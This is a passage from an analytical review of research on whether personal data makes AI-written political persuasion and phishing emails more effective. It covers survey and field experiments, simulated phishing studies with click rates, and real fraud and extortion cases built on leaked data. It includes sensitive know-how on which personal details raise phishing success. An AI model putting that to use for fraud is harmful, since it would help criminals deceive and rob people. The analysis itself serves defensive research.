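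*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise estimate. Across three experiments, 76,977 people in the United Kingdom discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data: putting the participant's initial opinion and explanation of it in the prompt, training models on conversations labelled with these answers and nine further facts about the participant, and training a separate program to choose the reply most likely to persuade that participant. Personal data made the models slightly more persuasive on average. The gain was distinguishable from zero, but no method added more than one point in any experiment.

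| Experiment | Effect of a message or conversation, in points | Extra effect of personal data, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 6.2 (generic message) | −1.4 (about −3.6 to +0.8) |
| Argyle and colleagues | about 2.5 to 4 | no clear gain; the design could detect 2 points or more |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 8.6 to 11.8 (conversations with leading models) | +0.43 (+0.22 to +0.64) |

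The interval in the first row is a rough estimate based on the published averages and p-value. It nearly rules out a gain of more than one point, so the results of the three experiments are fairly consistent.

Other changes to the model had much larger effects than personal data. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, opinions moved 2.29 points further than when they only told them to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness because OpenAI had trained the later one differently. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. By that measure, personal data had about the same effect as one and a half extra claims, and the most verbose model made more than 25 in a conversation when asked for information. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people,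 since the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

The totals in the table probably exaggerate what the same messages would achieve in everyday life, because participants were paid to read them and most people can close the page. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment on covert persuasion, with the result stated in its title. Some of the effect can last, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after one experiment, 36% to 42% of the original shift remained.

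*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) statistically combined the results of seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between human writers and models from 2020 to early 2025. The standardized difference was 0.02, where 0.2 usually counts as small, and results varied widely between studies. The analysis provides almost no evidence about the effect of personal data, because only one of its 12 estimates involved personalization, the one from Salvi's debates.

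### Donations and live advertisements

Opinions are easy to change on a questionnaire because people give up nothing by answering differently. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave participants a ten-cent bonus, which they could keep or divide among six cancer charities. Each charity had a short social media post appealing for donations, written by either a person or GPT-4.5. The posts were generic, tailored to the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone with different traits.

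In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly tailored posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones. In a second, with 642 people, correctly tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to about a quarter of a cent. Because people were dividing a fixed sum, it may reflect money that moved from one charity to another.

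The gain in the second experiment may have come more from the human writers than from the model. Caffier and colleagues reused the model's posts from the first experiment, where tailoring had brought no clear gain. They replaced the human posts with new ones by members of the public, who wrote the tailored versions for people like themselves. Readers then clicked "like" more often on tailored human posts than on generic human ones, but showed no such preference among the model's posts. This evidence is only suggestive, because the effect of tailoring on donations did not differ significantly between human and model posts.

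In 2026 El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues tested personalized advertisements on Meta's platforms, rather than in a survey, for *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* They used three models to write advertisements for a newspaper article, each aimed at one of four groups in the United Kingdom: women, men, people aged 18 to 24 or people over 55. Some versions changed the tone, some introduced themes that the model associated with the group, and others emphasized parts of the article likely to appeal to that group. The team ran these alongside a generic text and an image with no text. The four tests reached about 12,700 users in total.

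None of the three strategies significantly increased overall engagement, meaning likes, comments, shares and saves. Among older adults, 14% of those reached interacted with the version whose tone was tailored to them, compared with 19% for the generic text, and the statistical model also showed a significant loss for this group. The test was not very sensitive, though. Among women, 26% interacted with the image without text, compared with 21% for the generic advertisement, which suggests that many users reacted to the picture and hardly read the words.

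Meta's software also chose who saw each version, based on its predictions of who would respond. El Fraihi and colleagues therefore don't treat the test as a true randomized experiment. In a separate test without targeting instructions, they found that the wording affected these choices. Men made up 62.7% of the audience for the image without text, but 54.4% when the advertisement had text in a tone meant for women. But two of the three versions written for older adults reduced that group's share of the audience from 14% to 8%. Personal data may therefore help an advertiser reach particular people even when it doesn't help persuade them.

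### Why the results differ

Personalization can only work if different people respond to different arguments. Suppose argument A moves younger readers by seven points and older readers by five, while argument B moves younger readers by five and older readers by six. If the two groups are equally large, sending A to everyone moves opinions by six points on average. Sending each group its best argument moves them by 6.5, so perfect matching gains only half a point. Sending each group the wrong argument moves them by five. The model would have to choose correctly more than two-thirds of the time to do better than sending A to everyone.

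Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several reasons why tailored messages could do worse than generic ones on China and NATO. The best arguments on these questions may appeal to nearly everyone, and GPT-4 may have been wrong about what particular groups believe. It may also have reduced the members of a group to a stereotype. A model told that someone is a 60-year-old Republican from Texas may produce an argument that fits the stereotype but bores the actual reader.

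A strong generic message leaves less room for personal data to improve it. GPT-4's messages moved opinions by six points without any information about the reader, and the information-heavy conversations in the British experiments were even more persuasive. Newer models will probably use personal data more skilfully, but they will probably also write better generic arguments, so the difference in persuasiveness between personalised and generic messages could grow or shrink.

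The choice of comparison also explains part of the disagreement. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, correctly tailored messages moved opinions 1.7 points more than messages tailored to false facts, but 1.4 points less than generic ones. Neither difference was significant overall. On NATO, however, correctly tailored messages moved opinions significantly more than falsely tailored ones (5.62 points against 0.96), though the generic message moved them more than either. Researchers who compared only matched and mismatched messages on this issue would have concluded that personalization works. Matz and colleagues made only that comparison in most of their experiments.

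The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz offered another explanation in a published letter. They argued that a null result was to be expected in the political experiments because the models received only simple demographic facts, and that psychological traits would work better. Hackenburg and Margetts, in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), wrote that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes and that campaigns can actually obtain these facts, though they agreed that richer data might help. But a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation, because Salvi's team supplied only six demographic facts and found the largest estimated gain in any of the opinion experiments.

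Small samples probably explain more. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates in each of their main groups, which is why their interval includes both no gain and a very large one. An experiment of that size could not reliably detect a gain of 0.43 points. If people's final opinions vary with a standard deviation of 15 points after allowing for their initial opinions, researchers would need about 19,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Small experiments can reach statistical significance only when their estimates happen to be large, so their positive results are likely to be overestimates.

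Studies also tend to find more favourable results when they ask how persuasive a message seems than when they measure what people would do. In a preregistered experiment by Matz and colleagues, 320 people each saw one iPhone advertisement and one political speech. They rated messages that matched their traits as more effective but were not willing to pay or donate significantly more. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar pattern in charity appeals by conversational agents, where changes in the agent's style affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations. In the advertising test by El Fraihi and colleagues, older adults who were surveyed thought their peers would prefer the version with the adapted tone, but that version lost engagement.

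The use of ratings doesn't fully explain the disagreement either, because Salvi and colleagues measured opinions directly, as the large political experiments did. After the correction, their result no longer conflicts with those experiments, since a gain of half a point would fit all of them. Only the $117 figure for a weekend in Rome still conflicts with this, and it comes from one small experiment on stated intentions that found no significant gain for sneakers.

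### Whether leaked data would do better

The participants in these experiments volunteered their data, except in the Meta test, which targeted users by the age and sex the platform held for them. Leaked data differ in ways that could make personalization more or less effective.

Volunteered data are mostly accurate and current, because participants describe themselves shortly before they read the message. Leaked profiles contain old addresses, other people's records and traits that a model has guessed. Such errors can make a message seem less persuasive. In the second donation experiment, readers rated GPT-4.5's posts as less persuasive when they were tailored to the wrong traits (4.55 out of 7) than when they were generic (4.94), and correct tailoring did not raise the rating (4.93).

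Private messages, however, contain details that questionnaires don't collect, such as what someone fears and whom they trust. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that some "difficult-to-obtain background information" might change more minds than the traits they used. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the closest test of this so far, giving models each participant's own explanation of their opinion. This added less than a point, even though the explanation was probably more useful for changing that opinion than most of what a stolen mailbox would contain. A model can also learn a person's objections during a conversation, which makes advance knowledge less valuable there than in a single letter.

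A Google DeepMind team has tested richer profiles, but not their effect on political opinions. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a model about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's model received a summary of each person's answers to a questionnaire about their life, personality and habits, which took 26 minutes on average. Another group's model received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, which an outsider might also supply from a stolen chatbot history. Over the five days, participants came to see the model as more competent, more useful and closer to them, mainly because of repeated contact rather than the personal data. Personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information. The team had planned for about 380 people per group to detect moderate effects, so it could easily have missed an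 effect as small as those in the political experiments.

The models in the opinion experiments may also have been too weak to use a detailed profile well. Matz and colleagues originally wanted to give ChatGPT each person's full personality profile, but it wrote one sentence for each trait instead of combining the traits into a single appeal. Current models can read much longer profiles and connect the facts in them. None of these experiments has tested whether access to a person's stolen mailbox helps current models change that person's opinion, so the small gains measured from 2023 to 2025 may understate what is possible now.

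Even so, the data would have to produce a large increase to matter for political persuasion. If private messages tripled the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, it would reach about 1.3 points, still well below the gain they got by telling a model to use more facts. A political campaigner would probably gain more by spending money on reaching more people than on buying stolen messages.

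Leaked data may matter more when the subject is relevant only to some people. The political experiments assigned issues at random, and a good generic argument about NATO can work on almost anybody. But an offer to settle a tax debt is irrelevant to most people, because they don't owe one. If one person in 100 has such a debt, a sender who knows which person it is can write only to them. The data helps by identifying the recipient, even if the message is no more persuasive than a generic letter about tax debts.

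Hackenburg and Margetts also told GPT-4 not to reveal that it knew anything about the reader, partly because earlier research had found that people think less of a message once they realize it was targeted at them. A political message that mentioned the reader's recent hospital visit would probably alarm them. In a message that claims to come from the hospital, the same detail could make the sender seem genuine, and the reader would only have to click a link, not change an opinion.

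## Whether personal details make phishing emails work better

A phishing email only has to look ordinary for the few seconds before the recipient clicks a link, so the small effects of personal data on political views are a poor guide to how much the data would help a fraudster. Researchers have tested phishing separately, usually by sending people imitation phishing emails that link to a harmless page.

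In an early study, *Spear phishing with large language models* (2023), Julian Hazell had models write emails to more than 600 members of the British Parliament, using facts from Wikipedia, for a few cents each. Hazell never sent the emails, so the study showed that models could produce them in bulk, but not whether anyone would click.

As in the opinion experiments, measuring the effect of personal details requires a comparison with equally well-written generic messages sent to similar people. In most phishing experiments, the groups or the emails also differ in some other way. Reported gains range from about one and a half times as many responses to almost eight times as many, and they tend to be larger when the groups or emails are less alike.

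### From a rating to a loss

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Some ask people how convincing or suspicious an email looks, or what they would do if they received it. Both kinds of answer are easy to collect without putting anyone at risk, but people pay far more attention to an email in a survey than they would on a busy morning. Others measure actual behaviour using the *click rate*, the share of delivered messages in which the recipient clicked the link.

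Even a click seldom costs the recipient anything by itself, although some malicious pages can infect a device. The sender usually needs the person to type a password or card number into the page that opens, and then has to turn this into money before a bank or employer steps in. The expected loss from one delivered email is roughly

loss = *c* × *g* × *t* × *a*

where *c* is the chance that the recipient clicks, *g* the chance that someone who has clicked gives up the information, *t* the chance that the thief can turn it into money, and *a* the amount stolen. Most field experiments have measured only *c*.

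Personalizing a phishing email may increase clicks without increasing stolen passwords by the same proportion. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 people click on a generic email and half of these enter their password, so the sender gets 30 passwords. A personalized email might get 100 clicks, but if many of the extra visitors are just curious and only 35% of all visitors enter a password, the sender gets 35. The share of visitors who enter a password could also rise, since people who trust the email more may be more willing to fill in the form.

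### The experiment in Braunschweig

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of personalized phishing by language models. The researchers worked with the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, which regularly sends its staff imitation phishing emails as training, and assigned one email to each of 7,741 employees. Starting with only email addresses, they searched the web and found information about 4,010 people. They found nothing about the other 3,731, so those people could receive only generic emails.

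For 3,310 of the people with a web presence, small open-weight models summarized the search results into a profile, chose a suitable invented sender from a list, and wrote an email. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and ran on the team's own hardware, at a total cost of about three cents per email. Most of the emails were about academic matters such as conferences, seminars and joint projects.

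A senior researcher with experience in phishing wrote to another 100 people, chosen at random from those with a web presence. The researcher spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. Everyone else received one of two generic emails. One was a password-reset notice for the university's file-sharing service, adapted from an earlier training exercise. The other was an invitation to a staff survey, which the team selected from three drafts by GPT-4o.

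The published click rates are 10.0% for the emails personalized by the models, 24.2% for those personalized by the researcher, 4.1% for the password notice and 3.7% for the survey invitation. The 10.0% is slightly too low because the team divided the 330 clicks by the number of emails sent. For the other groups, the team divided by the number that arrived. Doing the same here, with 3,177 emails, gives 10.4%.

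A week before the first emails, the university told all the employees that an exercise was coming, but not when. It also sent them training material and told them to delete anything suspicious. Because unwarned employees clicked more often in earlier research, Czybik and colleagues regard their own rates as a lower bound. That is reasonable for the rates, but the warning may have exaggerated the advantage of personalization. The password notice closely resembled those in earlier exercises, so staff who had just been reminded of their training may have found it easier to recognize than an invitation to a conference in their own field.

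The university also added the team's server to its spam filter's list of approved senders so that every email could reach the inbox. Criminals wouldn't be on that list, although the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the team tested them. The click rates therefore apply only to phishing emails that are delivered. To estimate the rate for all emails sent, an attacker would have to multiply them by the share that gets through the filter.

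### Whether personalization "almost triples" the click rate

Czybik and colleagues write in their abstract that personalization by language models "almost triples" the click rate. They give a more exact ratio of 2.74, based on click rates of 10.8% for all personalized emails and 3.9% for all generic ones. But the 10.8% includes the researcher's 99 delivered emails, which were much more successful than the models'. Without them, the ratio is 2.6.

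The choice of recipients matters more. All the personalized emails went to people with a web presence, while 85% of the generic emails that arrived went to people without one. The team foresaw this problem and sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people with a web presence, 200 at each of three profile lengths. An appendix gives the results for groups of about 90 people, with click rates from 3.3% to 7.6%. The table below combines the two generic emails to make the groups larger, and counts only emails that arrived.

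| Recipients | Clicked on the model's personalized email | Clicked on a generic email | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No web presence | none sent | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) | |
| Short profile | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Medium profile | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Long profile | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |
| All with a web presence | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |

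People with a web presence clicked on the same generic emails more often than people without one (5.9% against 3.6%). This may be partly because addresses that appear nowhere online include more accounts that their owners rarely open. Some of these addresses no longer worked, and only 79% of survey invitations to people without a web presence arrived, compared with 88% of those to people with one.

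Among comparable people, personalization multiplied the click rate by about 1.8 (95% confidence interval roughly 1.25 to 2.5), or by 1.9 when counting emails sent instead of emails delivered. An attacker would get about 45 more clicks for every 1,000 emails delivered. The effect is real, but "almost doubles" would have been a fairer summary.

Even this ratio mixes the effect of personal details with the effect of having a model write the email, because one of the generic emails was an old training template. The survey invitation is a closer match, since a model wrote it too. Of the 264 people with a web presence who received it, 18 (6.8%) clicked. Compared with the survey invitation, the personalized emails had a ratio of 1.5, with an interval of 0.96 to 2.4, which just includes no gain.

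The emails also differed in topic. An academic may be more interested in a conference than in a staff survey, whether or not the email mentions their research. Nobody in Braunschweig received a generic conference invitation, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the personal details and how much from the topic. A sender who knows only that an address belongs to a university could choose the same topic.

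The researcher's emails suggest that the writer's skill matters at least as much as the facts. The researcher used the same kind of information as the models but got more than twice their click rate, and about four times the rate of generic emails sent to people with a web presence. With only 99 delivered emails, all written by one person, the true rate could be anywhere from 17% to 34%, but even the lower end is well above the models' rate.

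Czybik and colleagues chose small models because they assumed an attacker would want to keep the work off other companies' servers. When they tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it wrote better profiles. The models available at the end of 2026, including open-weight ones, are far better than the small ones they chose, so a current attacker could probably get closer to the researcher's 24.2%. Better models would also write better generic emails, but the experiment has no equivalent benchmark for those.

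### Why long profiles did worse

In Braunschweig, giving the model more information about someone did not make its emails more effective. The click rate was about the same for short and medium profiles, and half as high for long ones, which had more than 656 tokens (words or parts of words). Each group had more than 1,000 people, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Czybik and colleagues attribute this to how the models use the facts, arguing that a model given only a few repeats them directly, while a model given many paraphrases, drifts off topic and writes a vaguer email. As evidence, they compare the words in the profiles with those in the emails. In 70% of the emails based on long profiles, the most frequent words hardly overlapped with those of the profile, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long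 profile and 18% of those in a shorter one.

These differences look too small to explain why clicks fell by half. 17% of a long profile is more text than 18% of a short one, so the prominent recipients may well have received emails with more personal detail. The team also measured how closely each profile followed the web pages it summarized. This similarity fell both from short to medium profiles and from medium to long, yet people with medium profiles clicked almost as often as those with short ones.

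Another explanation is that prominent people are warier. Someone with a long public record is more likely to be a professor, or a spokesperson who gets a lot of unwanted email. If they were warier of email in general, they should also have clicked less on the generic emails, but their click rate was 5.5%, the same as for people with short profiles. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because only 183 of them received a generic email, so their true rate could be anywhere between 3% and 10%.

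Well-known academics may be especially wary of unsolicited invitations to conferences and collaborations, which they receive often and which the models wrote. They would also notice sooner if an invitation got their field slightly wrong. This wariness would lower clicks on the personalized emails but not on the generic ones, which fits the results, though Czybik and colleagues did not test this explanation. Long profiles may also contain more errors, since the models sometimes mixed up people with similar names.

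To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the model a full profile for half of the prominent people and a few facts for the other half. In Braunschweig, the length of a profile depended on the person, so the results don't show that adding leaked records to someone's profile would make that person less likely to click. Having many public facts was still of little use to these particular models, whose emails got only 1.2 times the generic click rate with the longest profiles.

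### Stronger models and weaker comparisons

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) used more capable models and reported a much larger effect. They recruited 101 people around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work, which made it easier to find the right person online. GPT-4o then searched for public information about them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails.

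The team randomly assigned participants to four groups of about 25. The click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for emails the system wrote by itself, 56% when people could correct its work, and 54% for emails by human experts. The claim that models now match experts at phishing comes from this result. With so few people, the true rate for the fully automated emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%.

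The team made the control email from spam in their own inboxes, toning it down until email programs stopped blocking it. It lacked personal detail, but its offer and writing quality also differed from those of the other emails, so the jump from 12% to 54% does not show how much the detail helped. The experts' email is a more useful comparison. It invited recipients to apply for a place on a research project that would suit people from many disciplines. It relied on little more than the participants' membership of universities, yet it was as successful as emails based on research into each person.

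At face value, this means a well-chosen offer can work without a detailed profile, but the comparison is uncertain. A formatting error changed how the link looked in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who received those emails clicked, for reasons that are unclear. The published figures imply that five of the other 13 recipients clicked, or 38%. The real difference between the experts and the model could be large in either direction.

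Participants' own explanations suggest that the details had some influence. About 40% of those who commented on the model's emails mentioned personalization as a reason for trusting them, compared with about 20% for the expert emails and nobody in the control group. But people are not always good at explaining why they clicked, and personalization is an obvious reason to give when an email is full of references to their work.

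Heiding and colleagues also tried to estimate how much such emails would earn, but found no credible figure for how often a click leads to money. So they assumed that phishing victims behave like visitors to ordinary commercial websites, a small share of whom become customers.

The largest ratio comes from *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis by Maroni (2026) at the Politecnico di Milano. Maroni's system used Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess a person's name from their email address, look for their social media profiles and write about one of their interests. Eight of 28 students clicked on these emails, compared with one of 27 who received a generic phishing email, a ratio of almost eight. The first group had volunteered through a form their professors handed out and agreed to the use of their data. The university's IT department supplied the second group, who received their emails about three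 weeks later. Maroni thinks the volunteers were more cautious because they expected something, but they may equally have been more curious. Any ratio is also unreliable with only one click in the comparison group.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 model-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked on at least one. They call these people "compromised", though the participants had only opened a link to a page about the research. Counted per email, the rate is 4.5%, close to the rate for generic emails in Braunschweig. The published example offers a free coffee, and its only personal detail is a name. The experiment is evidence that such emails can attract clicks from older people, but it had no comparison group and did not test whether using a profile of the recipient makes the emails more effective.

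None of these click rates represents the general population. Much of the gap between 54% and 10% is probably due to the difference between students who had signed up to receive marketing emails and employees who had just been warned about phishing.

### Details that help and details that hurt

The cleanest comparison, *Spear phishing in organisations explained* (2017), predates current language models. Researchers sent phishing emails to 593 employees and gave a random half of the emails a personalized opening. They counted how many people handed over personal information, which is closer to real harm than a click. In the generic group 19% did so, compared with 29% in the personalized group. Because the openings were assigned at random, the opening phrase alone explains the increase, rather than differences between the recipients.

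If one correct detail brings much of the benefit, the others may add little. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) examined this by comparing emails written with four levels of personal detail. They asked 180 working adults in the United States about their jobs and had GPT-4o write eight emails for each person. At the first level, the model was given only the workplace. The second level added the person's name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a coworker's first name and a project they shared. Participants knew every email was an imitation and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

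The share of people who said they would open the link was 31.9% at the first level, 36.4% at the second, 36.3% at the third and 43.0% at the fourth. Only the fourth was clearly different from the first. These percentages measure stated intentions, not how many people would click at work, but the comparison between levels is fair because each person judged emails at all four.

The coworker's name may account for most of the gain at the top level. In 300 of the 358 emails at that level, a named sender mentioned the coworker, and participants said they would open the link in 47.3% of these. The published totals imply about 21% for the other 58, lower than for emails with no personal information. Francia and colleagues did not plan this comparison, and which emails mentioned the coworker in this way depended on what the model wrote, so the two sets may differ in other respects. The pattern agrees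 with an older result cited in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026), in which information from a person's social network raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%.

Personalization also seemed to change what people did when they didn't want to open the link. In these cases, the share who chose to report the emails fell from 37% at the first level to 28% at the fourth, while the share who would delete them rose from 14% to 20%. If employees behave like this at work, a company's security team would receive fewer reports of the most carefully targeted emails.

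Wrong details made participants trust the emails less. When participants explained their judgments, a third of their comments about personalization were negative. One person received an email about lesson plans but did not use any, and another said their workplace had no events team. Others said a real request would have come by phone or through the company's chat program. A model can copy a job title correctly and still write an email that doesn't fit how people in that office communicate.

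Maroni's thesis has the only figures on how such errors affect clicks. Eight of the 23 students addressed by the right name clicked, compared with none of the five addressed by the wrong name. This difference could easily be chance, since five people who each had a 35% chance of clicking would all abstain about 12% of the time. The topic made a clearer difference. Half of the 14 students who received an email about something that interested them clicked, compared with one of the 14 whose topic was irrelevant or vague. Two students wrote back to correct the sender, one about the name and the other about a supposed interest.

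More specific personal details do not always make a phishing email work better, even when they are correct. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a Utrecht University thesis, describes a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services firm. Emails personalized by GPT-4o and a smaller version of it led to more clicks and more completed actions than the firm's earlier generic emails. But emails that referred to the organization led more people to complete the requested action than emails about the individual. The thesis suggests that too much personal detail may arouse suspicion. The comparison with the earlier emails is weak because staff and circumstances may have changed in between, but this does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of personalization.

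Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues tried a richer source, the public Instagram posts of 200 people. Five models used the posts to write 17,916 emails, which the team did not send. Most of the useful information came from the first ten or so posts. Very little of it appeared in the emails, which typically contained only one or two facts about the person and between 17 and 50 names, places and organizations in all, most of them made up. This is another sign that the models of the time could not make much use of a long profile, or that a long profile was unnecessary.

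The team then asked 70 people to rate emails for suspicion on a scale from 1 to 5. The model's emails scored 2.75 and real phishing emails from an industry database scored 4.44. Genuine business emails scored about 3, so the raters found the model's phishing slightly less suspicious than legitimate correspondence. But they were judging emails to other people and couldn't know which details were false. A recipient who had never heard of the friend or club mentioned in an email would be harder to fool. The database consists of phishing emails that people reported, so it probably leaves out many of the most convincing ones.

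### Public details and leaked ones

None of the researchers who sent or showed these emails used leaked data. They took personal details from public pages or from the participants themselves, and in the Instagram emails the models invented most of the other details. How far the results apply to leaked data depends on what the sender uses a fact for.

When a fact only helps to choose a topic, it hardly matters whether the fact is public or leaked. The Braunschweig ratio of 1.8 is therefore a sensible starting point, though it comes from weak models at one university.

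Leaked data would let an attacker personalize emails to many more people. Web searches found nothing about 48% of the staff in Braunschweig, but many of them must have bought something online or signed a phone contract. Stolen customer files also list names next to email addresses, so the attacker doesn't have to guess the name, which Maroni's system got right only about half the time in tests on people with their own websites. It is uncertain how many more clicks the extra reach would bring, because people without a web presence were also less likely to click on generic emails. If some of them rarely open their email, a better profile will not help. Many leaked profiles also contain outdated or wrong facts, which could reduce clicks, since Francia's participants immediately noticed errors about their jobs.

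The experiments provide the least evidence about facts that seem to prove who sent an email, such as the number of a recent order. No one in these experiments received an email with a fact that only the supposed sender should have known. The coworker and the shared project in the experiment by Francia and colleagues come closest, and it was at this level that personalization had a clear effect. But the participants had typed in these details a few minutes earlier and knew that a model was using them, so the details could not prove anything about the sender. The effect might be considerably larger in a real inbox.

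Researchers could test this without using stolen data. A company already holds its customers' order numbers lawfully. With their agreement, it could send them a harmless imitation phishing email that includes the correct order number for a random half of them, then record who enters their details as well as who clicks. None of the teams described here did this, and the privacy review would be demanding. For now, the evidence on whether secret facts make a message seem genuine comes mostly from real frauds, which have no comparison group that received a generic message.

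## Fraud and extortion that used real leaked data

Criminals send messages that quote stolen personal data, but investigators usually see only part of each operation. They may not know how the emails were written, or how much people lost after clicking a link.

### Bank details in an email from "Amazon"

In October 2024 someone stole the records of about 20 million customers of the French internet provider Free, including the bank account numbers of five million. In *Oh non! Spear phishing campaign targets users in France*, Onut, Cassagne and Jourdan put the price of the data on the dark web at about $175,000, or less than one cent per customer. They also describe the resulting phishing emails, which they tracked for IBM from late March 2025.

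The emails said that the recipient's Amazon Prime subscription was about to renew for €480 a year. Each included the recipient's name, full postal address, bank account number and bank code. A button for cancelling the subscription led to a copy of the Amazon login page, where the senders collected passwords. Some versions also asked for full credit card details.

None of this data came from Amazon, so a leak from one company can help criminals impersonate another. Recipients may have assumed that only a company entitled to charge them would know their account number. European companies also use that number to collect direct debits, so the €480 seemed about to leave the account named in the email, which gave recipients a reason to hurry.

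By 25 April, Onut and colleagues had observed 17 waves of these emails, all run from the same server. More than 160,000 people had clicked on the link in the previous month, over 32,000 of them in the last four days. At first the visitors came in bursts, with long gaps between waves. By late April the traffic was continuous, peaking in the morning and dropping to little at night.

Onut and colleagues count everyone who opened the link as a "victim". They do not report how many entered a password or lost money. Their charts count internet addresses, so the total may include some people twice, such as those who opened the link both at home and on a mobile network.

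The click rate is also unknown, because nobody outside the operation knows how many emails were sent. If the senders wrote once to each of the five million people whose bank details they had, 3.2% clicked. If they wrote to all five million in each of the 17 waves, they sent 85 million emails and only 0.2% led to a click. In Braunschweig, about 4% of recipients clicked on generic emails, and at that rate four million emails without any personal facts would also have produced 160,000 clicks. The case shows that criminals use leaked bank details on a large scale, but not that the details made people more likely to click.

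The senders did not need a language model for this, and Onut and colleagues do not mention one. Everyone received the same story, with only the name, address and bank details changed. Mail merge, a function in office software since the 1980s, can fill in these details from a table. A model might have written the French text, but the senders needed to write that only once for each version, so a model would have saved them very little work.

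A template is arguably better than a model for this purpose because it copies an account number exactly. The models in several phishing experiments mixed people up or invented details, and one wrong digit could make the recipient suspicious. The emails were closer to generic phishing with personal details filled in, since nobody wrote any of them for a particular recipient, though IBM's team calls them spear phishing.

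Phishing aimed at customers of the same group continued long afterwards. *Convincing Free Mobile phishing emails appear after data breach* (Boursier, 2026) describes an email of 30 September 2026 that demanded €9.99 for an unpaid bill from the group's mobile operator and led to a form for card details. By then the French data protection regulator had fined the operator €27 million for failing to protect its customers' data. Many earlier scams had been badly written, but this one closely imitated the company's real emails and website. Either a language model or copying from a genuine email could explain the improvement. Boursier does not mention any stolen data in the message. The senders may have used the leaked list to find the operator's customers, or simply written to many French addresses.

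### Choosing victims by their wealth

In May 2025, Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange, announced that criminals had bribed customer-support workers outside the United States to copy customer records. It later told the attorney general of Maine that the theft affected 69,461 people. The records included names, phone numbers, images of identity documents, account balances and transaction histories, but no passwords.

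According to Coinbase, the criminals wanted a list of customers they could contact while posing as the company, to trick them into handing over their cryptocurrency. They could use the balances to decide whom to contact first, and mention a recent transaction to help convince the customer that the call was genuine. When a customer transfers cryptocurrency directly to a thief, the thief doesn't have to turn a stolen password into money, and no bank can reverse the transfer. The criminals then demanded $20 million from Coinbase in exchange for not publishing the data. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information about them.

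Coinbase told US securities regulators that it expected to spend $180 million to $400 million on reimbursing customers and repairing the damage. That is about $2,600 to $5,800 for each person affected, although many of them probably lost nothing and a few lost a great deal. Of the cases described here, this one has the clearest link between stolen personal data and large losses. But the total does not measure how much the stolen data contributed, because it includes other costs and because fraudsters also pose as Coinbase to people whose records never leaked. In its announcement, the company described bribery and impersonation and did not mention a language model.

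In the 2026 theft from the online bank Revolut, the criminals selected wealthy customers before they had any of the bank's records, reportedly by studying blockchain records, the public ledgers of cryptocurrency payments. According to Muncaster (2026), in *Revolut Customers Targeted with New Wave of Phishing Attacks*, they used stealer logs to enter email accounts at the Italian interior ministry and then, posing as police, asked Revolut for information about those customers. They seem to have approached Revolut's Lithuanian company because it must legally answer investigation orders from other EU countries.

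Much of this account comes from the criminals themselves, but Revolut admitted that it had answered fraudulent requests from a real government address, as Martin (2026) reports in *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*. A customer whose records the group posted as proof did not dispute that the records were genuine.

The theft affected about 680 customers, according to The Irish Times' *Hackers demand Revolut hand over $3m ransom amid data breach* (2026). The group gave Revolut 24 hours to pay $3 million and threatened to sell the records to other criminals. The demand comes to about $4,400 per customer, several hundred thousand times the price of a Free customer's record. A ransom demand is not a market price, and Revolut would also have been paying to protect its reputation, but the figure suggests that criminals expect to make far more money from detailed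 records of a few wealthy people than from basic records of millions.

### Phishing that follows the news of a breach

On 14 September 2026, two days after Revolut confirmed the theft, a customer received a text threatening to restrict their account unless they confirmed their identity. It appeared in the same conversation as the bank's real messages. IntelFusions' *Revolut customers phished two days after breach news* (2026) notes that this is easy because senders can forge the name that a phone uses to group texts. Another customer opened a phishing link and saw an imitation of Revolut's video identity check, followed by a request for their password. The page may also have recorded the customer's face, which could help the criminals pass a real identity check elsewhere.

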